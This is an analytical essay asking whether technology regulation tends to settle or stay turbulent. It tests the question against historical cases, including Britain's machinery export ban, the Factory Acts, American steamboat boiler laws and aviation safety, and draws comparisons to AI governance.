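# Can regulation of transformative technologies settle? Historical cases and scenarios of turbulent transition

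## What a regulatory settlement is and how historical cases are used to predict one

Governments regulate technologies through statutes, agencies, technical standards, court rulings and treaties, some of which last for generations while others collapse or become irrelevant within a few years. A regulatory settlement is a set of rules and institutions for a technology that the main parties no longer try to overturn and that changes mostly through its own procedures. Drug approval in the United States is a fair example. Since 1962, manufacturers have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is effective as well as safe. Companies contest individual decisions and lobby for faster ones, but few campaign to abolish the requirement.

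A turbulent transition, by contrast, is a period in which a technology changes the economy or politics faster than institutions adapt, so that legislatures and courts keep overturning the rules, companies bypass them, or agencies fail to enforce them. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether to expect a settlement or a turbulent transition. Nobody can observe the outcome yet, so much of their argument is based on older technologies such as nuclear power, aviation and genetic engineering.

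Rules that last do not necessarily work, so years of survival alone are not a good measure of a rule's success. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) develops the example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act at length. Congress passed the act in 1986 to punish people who broke into government computers. An amendment in 1996 extended it to practically any machine connected to the internet, and its structure has stayed the same since then, while computers have become part of everyday life. The act forbids users to exceed their "authorized access". On a plausible reading, an employee who checked private email at work against company policy had broken a federal anti-hacking law. Lower courts disagreed about that reading for decades. The Supreme Court rejected it only in 2021, by six votes to three, in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons.

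Observers disagree about whether the FDA's rules work. Dickinson points out that the agency takes the blame when it approves a harmful drug, while the patients who suffered waiting for a good one are hard to count. Officials therefore have reason to be too cautious.

### Early ignorance and slow law

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the best-known obstacle to good timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but do not know what harm it will do. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His own example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could have changed its design easily,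 but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless. He advised people to prefer decisions they could correct, where mistakes are found quickly and cost little to undo. Genus and Stirling point to related advice that later writers neglected, such as keeping several technical options open and building many small units instead of a few huge ones. Croy objects that correctability costs money, and early on nobody can say how much to spend on it. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have priced the equipment to monitor it either. The approach therefore still requires some ability to predict, which Croy thinks usually exists to some degree.

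The record since 1980 supports Croy more than the bleak version of the dilemma. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* covers some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often caught up with new risks. This was easiest where a new product did harm in a familiar way, such as through exhaust gases. Control also held where a few competent organisations ran the dangerous equipment and built in layers of backup, as in civil aviation and nuclear power, and where the risk arose inside laboratories that depend on public funding. Control came slowly where scientists had only just discovered the mechanism of harm, as with the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Other hard cases are technologies whose harm depends mainly on how people use them, such as smartphones, and those where a single name covers many different activities. The article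 puts AI in this last group. It also notes that a few decades without a rare catastrophe might reflect luck.

The pacing problem is the gap between a technology and the law that governs it when the technology changes faster. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some activities fall under obsolete rules and others under no real oversight. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, give the example of ozone in American air-pollution law. Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a change in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically.

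Dickinson traces much of the slowness to what administrative lawyers call ossification. Before an American agency can issue a rule, it must complete cost-benefit studies and other analyses and pass internal review, and its lawyers write the text with a possible court challenge in mind. By the time the rule takes effect, the practice it targets may have changed.

The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma are separate problems, though people often cite them together, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) does for AI. A parliament that could legislate overnight would escape the pacing problem but still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know what to enact.

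### Why some reforms last

Neither idea explains why some laws last and others don't. Political scientists have studied that question mostly outside technology. Paul Pierson's article *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) did much to establish the idea of policy feedback, which is that a law creates groups that defend it because they benefit or attack it because it harms them. Social Security, the American public pension, for example, gave millions of retired people an income and a shared reason to protect the program. When the Reagan administration proposed cutting early-retirement benefits in 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 against the idea.

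Eric Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), followed major American reforms in the years after they passed. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, and both parties celebrated it. But its beneficiaries were taxpayers in general, who were unorganised and had little reason to watch the tax code, while every industry that wanted its break back was organised and had reason to watch it. Later Congresses restored breaks and raised rates. On Patashnik's account, a reform settles after it passes, once people have reorganised their businesses and lives around it or it has destroyed the coalition that would have reversed it.

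Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that a small circle of officials and companies may run a field for decades while the public pays little attention. Then the field's image changes, new participants arrive, and policy shifts quickly. Pesticides are one of their cases. After the Second World War, farm officials and chemical makers managed them amid general enthusiasm. Criticism grew through the 1960s, and in 1972 the new Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of DDT. A quiet regulatory regime may therefore be settled, or it may not yet have faced serious opposition.

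### Whether rules ought to last

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, warn that policy feedback can entrench bad laws as well as good ones. They call statutes "sticky" because companies rebuild their business around a new law and a compliance industry grows up, and these groups then keep the law in place even if it is badly designed. They cite a Californian flammability rule for furniture that became a national standard in practice and spread flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health emerged only later. They also cite the environmental impact statement, which may cost between $250,000 and $2 million to prepare and whose benefits hardly anyone has measured.

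If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier want the statute to include three devices. A sunset clause makes the law expire unless the legislature renews it. A sunrise clause delays it until, say, the agency has the staff to enforce it. A mandatory review checks whether the law reduced the harm it targeted. They doubt that politicians will adopt any of these, so they would rather leave most disputes to the common law, the general rules on negligence, defects and defamation that judges adapt case by case.

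The computer-crime statute only partly supports their argument. It did remain in force after the conditions Congress had in mind had changed. But it worked badly because its wording was vague and broad, whereas they warn against wording too specific to adapt. The courts, which they trust, also took 35 years to give a final answer on the meaning of a basic term.

In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue instead that revising rules should be normal, and that regulators need the means to gather evidence and change course throughout the life of a rule. They accept that early rules often aim at the wrong thing. When steam trains were new, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the pressure vessels that exploded. But they argue that a decision not to act also shapes what gets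 built. They concede that revision is hard, because agreement on rules takes a lot of effort to reach and institutions tend to favour stability.

Both camps believe that rules stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. They disagree about whether a legislature can do anything about it, and neither offers much evidence. Dickinson and Frazier give a few bad examples but do not count how often statutes become outdated. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser name no regulator that has learned in the way they recommend. A regime can be settled even if its rules change, as when an agency rewrites its standards every three years and nobody disputes its right to do so.

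### What an analogy can show

A historical case can show that something is possible and how it came about, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely the same thing is to happen again. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects from early atomic research to reactor safety. Critics of such work usually object that the technologies differ: AI is software with many uses, private companies lead its development, and inspectors can count uranium more easily than programs.

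Hatz replies that many of these studies do not rely on close similarity. Some borrow concepts, as when one group of writers reworked mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear power will attack because both would perish, into a theory of how rivals might deter each other from a bid for AI dominance. Others use the nuclear record as a warning, and the differences help them because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Bold proposals from the 1940s also make it possible to discuss similar ones for AI. On this reading, great shocks briefly lead governments to consider ideas they would normally dismiss, even if most of those ideas fail.

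That is a convincing defence of the nuclear analogy as a source of ideas, but it gives less support to using the analogy for forecasts, because a concept can be useful, and a proposal worth discussing, however likely or unlikely rules for AI are to settle. Hatz also reports the objections that historians of the period raise to their own work, that there was only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with a different policy. She adds that AI is developing so quickly that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

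More historical cases would seem to help with prediction. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected episodes in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a promising technology, and he describes a selection in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). For centuries, English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, with some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima weapon, but it was never built. Maas counts about 160 candidate cases so far, many of which still need proper analysis.

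Maas suspects that even this is an undercount, because the weapons states abandoned are less well remembered than the ones they built, and later observers tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is also hard to establish that a technology was dropped for reasons other than its technical limits. Verfassungsblog, for example, attributes the early decline of the electric car to a view of petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries could explain much of it. Maas also warns that several conditions that favoured restraint in the past, such as long, expensive development with no profitable product along the way, look weaker or absent for AI.

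A more serious problem is how such lists are compiled. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a catalogue from a research group on the future of AI, includes a technology only if somebody had a strong incentive to pursue it and did not. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, describes the same group's case studies on geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, in all of which somebody held back or hesitated. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote those studies, gave a longer list in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, and a reader replied that it lacked alcohol prohibition, illegal drugs, online file sharing, and China's attempt to keep silk production to itself. In each of these cases, the authorities tried to stop something and failed. The reader also observed that people can make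 or do these things cheaply and out of sight, which is not true of a nuclear power station.

The selection problem is that a list of successes does not show how often attempts succeed. Suppose that 160 attempts at restraint had succeeded. The success rate would be 80 per cent if there were 200 attempts in all and 8 per cent if there were 2,000, but the list of successes would be the same. Many of Maas's cases were also not attempts at restraint. For example, nobody was trying to hold back the flying shuttle, a simple weaving device that inventors overlooked until 1733. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the failures of past technology regulation on a par with the successes, but it gives no count either.

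### Two expectations and five questions

Those who expect a settlement can point to a long record of controls that came late but lasted. Countries cleaned up car exhaust, for example, only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that when a harm is well understood, regulation tends to get easier over time, because the damage becomes harder to deny as the industry grows, and the claim that control is impossible becomes less convincing as engineers develop remedies. Hatz finds that the literature on domestic AI safety rules is fairly optimistic for the related reason that nuclear power and aviation offer tested methods to adapt. Heninger argues that if regulation did stop AI, the rest of society could carry on much as before.

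Those who expect turbulence think the comparison with car exhaust understates the scale of the change. Braden Allenby, in the volume on the pacing problem by Marchant and colleagues, takes the railway as his model and argues that "technology of any significance tends to be profoundly destabilizing", for institutions and culture as well as for markets. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of control so far. He describes one AI race among companies and another between superpowers, both limited only by money and physical constraints. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. The economist Samuel Hammond forecasts that private institutions will take over work that public ones can no longer do.

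Both expectations could hold for one technology. Rules for the safety of a machine may settle while the machine goes on upsetting employment, trade and the balance of power. A useful comparison therefore has to specify which rules it means, and it has to put the same questions to failures as to successes:

1. How long did it take until workable rules came?
2. How long did they last?
3. What held them in place?
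4. What changed or broke them?
5. Did they do their job?

The time it took to reach workable rules is a rough measure of the pacing problem, though it depends on whether one counts from the invention, the first sale or the first disaster. If the theory of policy feedback is right, companies, professions or voters who would have lost something by repeal should have helped keep the rules in place. Whether the rules did their job needs separate evidence, such as deaths, prices or violations, because rules can last a long time without working.

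## Factory machinery and steam boilers in the nineteenth century

The industrial revolution is probably the closest precedent for a technology that changes many kinds of work at once, although some writers on AI prefer the printing press. Britain first banned the export of its new machines, and later tried to limit the hours that children and women worked at them. The United States tried to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. The export ban collapsed, but the factory and boiler laws, after failing at first, produced rules that lasted for generations.

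### Britain's ban on exporting machines

In 1696 Parliament banned the export of stocking frames, which were knitting machines with more than 2,000 parts, and in 1719 it forbade skilled workers to emigrate. It widened the bans as inventors mechanised the cotton trade. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists further statutes in 1774, 1781, 1782, 1785 and 1786. The 1781 act covered all textile machinery, including models and plans, and the 1786 act extended the bans to equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather.

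Customs officers could not enforce these laws because exporters hid machine parts among permitted goods or bribed officials, and because a mechanic who left his tools behind looked like any other workman (Kelly and O'Rourke, 2023, *Industrial policy on the frontier*). Smugglers could also buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on Jeremy's research.

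The most famous evader was Samuel Slater, who learned how Richard Arkwright's spinning machines worked during nearly seven years as an apprentice in a Derbyshire mill. Some American states were offering rewards for the design. Slater sailed for the United States in 1789, and by the end of 1790 his firm had a water-powered mill running at Pawtucket, Rhode Island, as American Heritage's *1790 Two Hundred Years Ago* recounts. Many others emigrated too. According to a Macmillan history textbook, there were 300 or more British mechanics around Philadelphia in 1812.

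Parliament repealed the emigration ban in 1824. The ban on exporting machinery lasted until 1843, though by then the government was licensing many of the exports it prohibited. According to Hansard, William Gladstone, the minister responsible for trade, told the Commons that the law was a prohibition in name but that "in practice it was nugatory". Officers usually seized only some of a machine's parts. These were useless to anyone else, so the owner bought them back for a nominal sum and shipped them again.

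Gladstone also argued that the export ban now gave British manufacturers little advantage. Foreign mills had once paid 50 per cent more than British ones for their machinery. Since Belgium had begun to build its own, the difference had fallen to 20 to 30 per cent, and because foreigners would still pay freight and import duty on British machines, repeal would save them only 5 to 10 per cent. Machinery made up at most a twentieth of the value of the finished goods, so the ban protected an advantage of half a per cent of that value or less. Belgian machine exports had risen from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, a boom year. Charles Hindley, who represented the spinning town of Ashton, replied that the government could enforce the ban if it made machine builders register their output, because their workmen always knew which orders were going abroad. The House rejected his call for another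 inquiry by 96 votes to 18.

Policy feedback explains the repeal fairly well. The ban hurt machine builders, who had become influential by the 1840s, and the cotton manufacturers it was meant to help had largely stopped defending it. The free-trader Richard Cobden remarked in the debate that a few years earlier the manufacturers would have risen "as one man" against repeal.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the episode to ask whether regulation could prevent AI from pushing world economic growth above 30 per cent a year. They reason that the more a technology promises to raise output, the harder people will work to repeal or evade limits on it. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would also make capable systems cheaper to train, so enforcement would require increasing surveillance. Hardly any past technology offered gains on that scale, and they consider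 the machines of the industrial revolution among the nearest examples. They write that Britain did not meaningfully slow the spread of those machines. They conclude that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, but they do not rule out that it could, partly because large training runs need so much hardware that authorities could find them.

The ban is weak evidence for that conclusion. Britain wanted to deny the machines to its rivals while its own mills went on installing them. A limit on AI development would require governments to give up the gains themselves, which Britain never did. American controls on exports of chip-making equipment are a closer parallel, and regulators are better placed now because, according to the commentary on Jeremy, enforcement is far stronger and the equipment is far harder to copy than a spinning jenny.

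The ban may also have achieved something. Engelsberg Ideas' *ASML and the West's technology dilemma* calls its record "mixed", and a 50 per cent surcharge must have put off some foreign buyers. Gladstone was arguing for repeal, so he had good reason to stress the ban's futility. Measuring how much the ban delayed industry abroad would require an estimate of how fast that industry would have grown without it, which Erdil and Besiroglu do not offer.

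### Machine-breaking and the Factory Acts

Within Britain, Parliament removed old restrictions on machinery before it added new ones. A Tudor statute prohibited the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth. Workers who did this by hand petitioned for the statute's enforcement, but Parliament instead suspended the old woollen laws from 1803 and repealed them in 1809.

In 1811 stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing knitting frames belonging to employers whom they accused of cutting pay and producing shoddy goods. The attacks spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties and made frame-breaking a capital crime. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men, three of them for the murder of a mill owner. The Luddites, as these workers called themselves, did not stop the spread of the machines,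 and they had no legal way left to oppose it.

The first Factory Acts did little for mill workers. The act of 1802 limited apprentices, mostly pauper children, to twelve hours a day. The act of 1819 barred children under nine from working in cotton mills and limited those under sixteen to twelve hours a day there. Both acts relied for enforcement on local magistrates, many of whom were mill owners or friends of mill owners. Any inspector would have struggled to prove a child's age, because England had no civil register of births until 1837.

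In 1833 Parliament created four salaried inspectors who answered to the central government and could enter mills and prosecute. The same act limited children under 13 in most textile mills to 48 hours a week and young people under 18 to 69 hours. Four men could not watch thousands of mills, and the fines were small. But the inspectors documented evasion year after year and asked for stronger powers, and Parliament granted some of them in 1844.

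The Ten Hours Act followed in 1847, after a long campaign by textile workers, evangelical reformers and Tory landowners. It applied to women and to young people between 13 and 18. The economist Nassau Senior had warned a decade earlier that a shorter day would ruin the mills because they earned their entire net profit in the last hour, but this did not happen. Many owners got round the act by employing women and children in staggered shifts, which kept the mill open longer and made violations nearly impossible to detect. In 1850 a court ruled that this was legal, and Parliament then agreed a compromise that fixed the working day and allowed ten and a half hours of work instead of ten. After almost half a century, regulation had settled, and the remaining argument was mostly about which industries the rules should cover next.

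### What happened to wages

Between 1780 and 1840, machinery made British workers more productive without making them much richer. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent in that period and real wages by 12 per cent. He named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker grew by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

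In Allen's model, the new technology raised the demand for capital and the rate of profit. Owners invested much of that profit, and wages began to keep pace with output only once they had accumulated the capital the technology required.

Other historians dispute almost every number in this account. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculates growth in output per worker as 39 per cent. He also reports two higher estimates of wage growth for the same sixty years, 46.5 per cent from Gregory Clark and 35 per cent from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. With either estimate, the pause nearly disappears. Allen rejects Clark's series, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either one.

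Crafts's own objection concerns who received the gains. Allen adjusted wages for the cost of living, which is the right way to measure what workers could buy. But finding labour's share of national income requires comparing wages with the prices of what Britain produced, and some products, such as cotton cloth for export, were becoming much cheaper. Measured that way, labour's share rose slightly, from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44 per cent. Both agree that living standards lagged behind output for much of the period, but Crafts argues that the gains looked so poor mainly because productivity grew slowly. *When Did Growth Begin* attributes stagnant wages to rapid population growth.

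The Factory Acts play no role in any of these explanations for the recovery of wages. The acts limited working hours for women and children but left the distribution of income to the market. The rules that eventually settled therefore addressed only part of the turbulent transition that workers were living through in 1830.

### Steamboat boilers in the United States

Steam boilers posed a narrower problem than factory machinery. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that 3,270 people died in the American steamboat disasters between 1816 and 1848 that fed the demand for regulation. Alabama began to require inspections in 1826, and several western states followed. But Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that each state's law applied only to travel within its borders, which made it nearly useless on a river like the Mississippi.

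In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. Congress did not legislate, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. The institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. Few people on the rivers heard about the findings, because the institute published the report in its journal and printed only 500 separate copies.

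Congress passed a boiler inspection law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) argues that the law had almost no force. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, but the act gave them no criteria for judging boilers. Boat owners paid the inspector five dollars a visit, which was his only income from the work, so he had little reason to be strict. A visual check would have missed most defects anyway. The act also treated any explosion as evidence of negligence, but victims seldom sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

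Under the act of 1852, inspectors now worked for a federal Steamboat Inspection Service at public expense. Once a year they had to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. They could order repairs at any time. They also licensed engineers and pilots, an approach that aviation regulators later adopted. The U.S. Congress made a passenger vessel's papers conditional on compliance, so a boat without the required pumps, lifeboats and fire precautions could not legally sail.

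Langlois and colleagues give yearly rates of explosions and deaths on the western rivers and estimate how far passengers and crew travelled. Multiplying the rates by these distances gives the totals below.

| Western rivers | Boiler explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 24.6 |
| 1839–1845 | 61 | 450 | 7.7 |
| 1846–1852 | 90 | 1,107 | 10.1 |
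| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 2.8 |

Other counts are higher. *Steamboat Act of 1852* gives more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the act passed, compared with 238 on the western rivers in all of 1852. The larger figure probably includes deaths on other waters and from fires and collisions as well as explosions. Still, deaths clearly fell after the act. A campaigner for the law boasted in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the seven months since it took effect, and Langlois and colleagues' figures imply only ten explosion deaths there in all of 1853.

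Langlois and colleagues estimated the underlying trend in explosions per mile and found a large break from it for the 1852 law but none for the 1838 law. A simple before-and-after comparison would not show this difference, because deaths per mile fell by about 70 per cent after each law. Depending on the statistical model, boats had 65 to 80 per cent fewer explosions per mile after the 1852 law than the trend predicted. Applied to the traffic of 1853 to 1860, the earlier trend implies about 130 explosions, compared with the 47 that happened.

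They dispute a 1966 study by the historian John Burke, who described an unregulated system that failed until enlightened federal law replaced it. They argue that boats were getting safer all along as craftsmen improved the machinery. The "doctor pump", for example, kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was stopped at a dock, where most explosions happened. Several such devices became common just before the 1852 law, which may be getting credit for some of their effect.

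But their own figures support Burke more than their account suggests. Most of the early improvement came before 1840. Deaths per mile rose from 1839–1845 to 1846–1852, so craftsmen's improvements were not visibly solving the problem when Congress intervened.

### Do the steamboat acts hold lessons for AI?

One legal critique of California's Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, draws on the history of the steamboat acts. It argues that the 1838 act failed because it was vague and the 1852 act did better because it was specific, whereas the Californian bill left important details to officials and a new board. The critique also recommends a central, expert regulator. It cites the steamboat *Sultana*, which exploded in April 1865 with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,000 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate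 prisons. Well over a thousand died. In 1871 Congress put the local inspectors under firmer central control and let them cap passenger numbers. The critique concludes from this that the law should govern how people use a technology as well as how they build it.

The case for specific rules is only partly convincing. The act of 1852 set numerical requirements and tests, but it also licensed engineers, gave inspectors wide discretion and changed who paid them. Nobody can tell from the death rates which of these changes mattered most. Specific rules were also safer to write for steamboats than they would be for AI, because the western steamboat engine had reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s, so a pressure limit based on it would stay relevant for years.

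Precise numbers in a law can do damage while the machine it covers is still changing, a point made in the same critique's account of Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. Parliament had heavy steam traction engines in mind when it limited road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The speed limits then applied to light motor cars until 1896. Senate Bill 1047 had a similar weakness. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train, but the price of computing was falling so quickly that models above the first threshold would soon have cost less than $100 million.

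The Locomotive Act is also some evidence against Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, because it held back a valuable machine in Britain for three decades. However, cars in 1865 promised far smaller gains than Erdil and Besiroglu expect from AI, and other countries went ahead with cars.

The evidence for centralisation is weaker than the critique implies. Deaths had already fallen steeply by 1860, when inspection was still largely local, and one wartime disaster is not proof that a central office would have prevented it. British factories are better evidence for centralisation, since the rules there began to have some effect only when national inspectors replaced local magistrates. The advice to regulate use has the strongest support. The successful measures of 1852 included licensing engineers, and no boiler standard could have prevented the overloading of the *Sultana*.

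### The five questions for factories and boilers

| | British factories | American steamboat boilers |
|---|---|---|
| How long until workable rules came? | 31 years from the first act to the first inspectors, and 48 to the compromise of 1850 | 14 years from the first federal act, and 45 from Robert Fulton's first commercial steamboat in 1807 |
| How long did they last? | Special limits on women's hours lasted until 1986; the inspectorate joined a wider safety agency in 1975 | The inspection service lasted until the Second World War, when the Coast Guard took over its work |
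| What held them in place? | Inspectors, organised textile workers, and owners who obeyed and wanted competitors to do the same | Public anger after disasters, and western boat owners who gained from public inspection |
| What changed or broke them? | Parliament extended them to other industries from the 1860s | Congress centralised them in 1871; railways took much of the traffic |
| Did they do their job? | Partly: hours fell, but the law's share of the credit is uncertain | Largely, for boiler explosions; less so for fires and overcrowding |

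Boat owners on the western rivers supported regulation. They wanted the government to pay for inspections, and they backed the licensing of engineers, perhaps because it spared them some of the cost of training and selecting their own. At their urging, Congress also dropped the rule that an explosion counted as evidence of negligence. Working engineers were less content. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes their revolt against a patent safety device that the Treasury had introduced under the new regime.

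The factory acts are harder to judge than the boiler laws because no comparable data series separates their effect from the underlying trend. Economic historians who doubt their importance argue that better machines and rising adult earnings were already reducing the demand for child labour. The steamboat inspection service could fail badly even when its rules were sound. In June 1904 the excursion steamer *General Slocum* caught fire in New York's East River, and about a thousand people died. Many of them were wearing rotten life preservers that a federal inspector had approved a few weeks before.

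## Air travel: safety rules that lasted and price controls that did not

Since 1926 the American government has licensed pilots and inspected aircraft, much as it had earlier inspected steamboats. From 1938 it also decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. Congress ended the controls on routes and fares in 1978 but kept the safety rules and continued to add to them. Both sets of rules applied to the same airlines for forty years, so differences between industries or countries cannot explain why only the safety rules survived.

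### How the safety rules began

Airlines asked for safety regulation. In *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, the US aviation safety regulator recounts that industry leaders pressed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed the aeroplane would never reach its commercial potential without federal standards. WTOP's *America 250* explains that people would not book a ticket until they thought flying was safe.

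The act passed 23 years after the Wright brothers first flew and 12 years after the first scheduled airline service. The Commerce Department then moved quickly. According to the FAA, it issued its first rules that December and certified its first aircraft type, the Buhl Airster, in March 1927. Flying remained very dangerous. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety Soars to New Heights* reports 24 fatal accidents in 1929, or about one per million miles flown, a rate that would mean nearly 7,000 fatal accidents a year in modern traffic.

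Congress took longer to decide who should be in charge of safety. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, from 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) wrote the safety rules, investigated accidents and regulated fares, while another agency ran air traffic control. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Two years later Congress combined the separate safety duties in the new FAA.

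The international rules date from *The Chicago Convention* (1944), which 52 states signed. It set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 members. Members must accept each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if these meet ICAO's minimum standards, so a country that wants its airlines to fly abroad has a strong reason to meet them.

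### How the safety rules change

Most changes to safety rules start with an accident. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Congress created it in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975, because investigators may find that the FAA's own rules or air traffic controllers contributed to a crash. The NTSB can only recommend changes. The FAA decides whether to adopt them and has 90 days to reply. Courts cannot admit the NTSB's reports in lawsuits for damages, so airlines and manufacturers have less to lose by cooperating.

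In December 1974, for example, a TWA jet descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Within about a year the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares the jets of the 1960s and 1970s with the next generation, which had electronic displays and better terrain warnings. Fatal crashes in which the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87 per cent rarer in the newer jets. Investigators of the TWA crash also learned that a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, but TWA's pilots had never heard about it. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for reporting such near misses.

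New designs go through type certification. The manufacturer agrees with the FAA on how to show that a design meets the standards, then carries out the analyses and test flights. After the FAA certifies the type, each aircraft still needs its own airworthiness certificate. If a defect emerges later, the FAA can order every owner to fix it. A manufacturer that modifies an existing type needs approval mainly for the changes, which saves years of work but lets old designs avoid some newer standards.

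ICAO keeps its technical standards in annexes to the convention. Its Council of 36 member states can amend an annex by a two-thirds vote, and the amendment takes effect after about three months unless a majority of ICAO's members object. A country that does not change its own rules to match must notify ICAO within 60 days. Countries therefore have to opt out of a new standard, rather than opt in as they would with an ordinary treaty. In March 2022 the Council adopted standards on electronic pilot licences and other subjects, most of which applied from that November, according to KCAA's *ICAO Council adopts new amendments supporting electronic pilot licenses* (2022), a notice from Kenya's aviation authority.

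Amending the convention itself is far slower. In October 2016 governments signed amendments that would add four seats to the Council and two to its technical commission. ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026) reports that the amendments received the last of the 128 ratifications they needed in June 2026. A working paper on ICAO's website criticizes the fact that an amendment binds only the countries that have ratified it, even after it has enough ratifications.

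Compliance with the annexes is uneven. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found that governments had completed only 63 per cent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the convention requires. In Africa the figure was 19 per cent.

### Accident rates

American airlines had 17 fatal accidents in 1960 and one in 2010, when they flew almost seven times as far, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. Fatal accidents per mile fell by about 99 per cent. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to figures from Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The risk has roughly halved every decade.

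ICAO reports 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures for 2025, down from 0.27 in 2024. Deaths nevertheless rose from 296 to 387, mostly because the Air India crash in June killed 260 people. Annual figures also depend on what each organization counts. ICAO counts four fatal accidents for 2025. IATA counts eight, or about 0.21 per million flights, because its definition is wider. Airbus counts three because it covers only larger Western-built jets and leaves out the Air India crash until investigators establish the cause.

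Better engineering accounts for some of the improvement in safety. Airbus, which has a commercial interest in this explanation, emphasizes better aircraft but also mentions effective regulation and training. American commuter airlines show how hard it is to separate the causes. In the late 1970s they were at least six times as dangerous as the large carriers, and their safety improved dramatically after the FAA tightened their rules in 1978. But Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, attributes most of that improvement to larger, turbine-powered aircraft.

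Comparisons between countries are better evidence that oversight matters. Manufacturers sell much the same aircraft everywhere, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the countries with the worst records as in those with the best. Older fleets and poorer airports probably explain part of the gap, but good aircraft are clearly not enough to make flying safe.

### Why control of fares and routes ended

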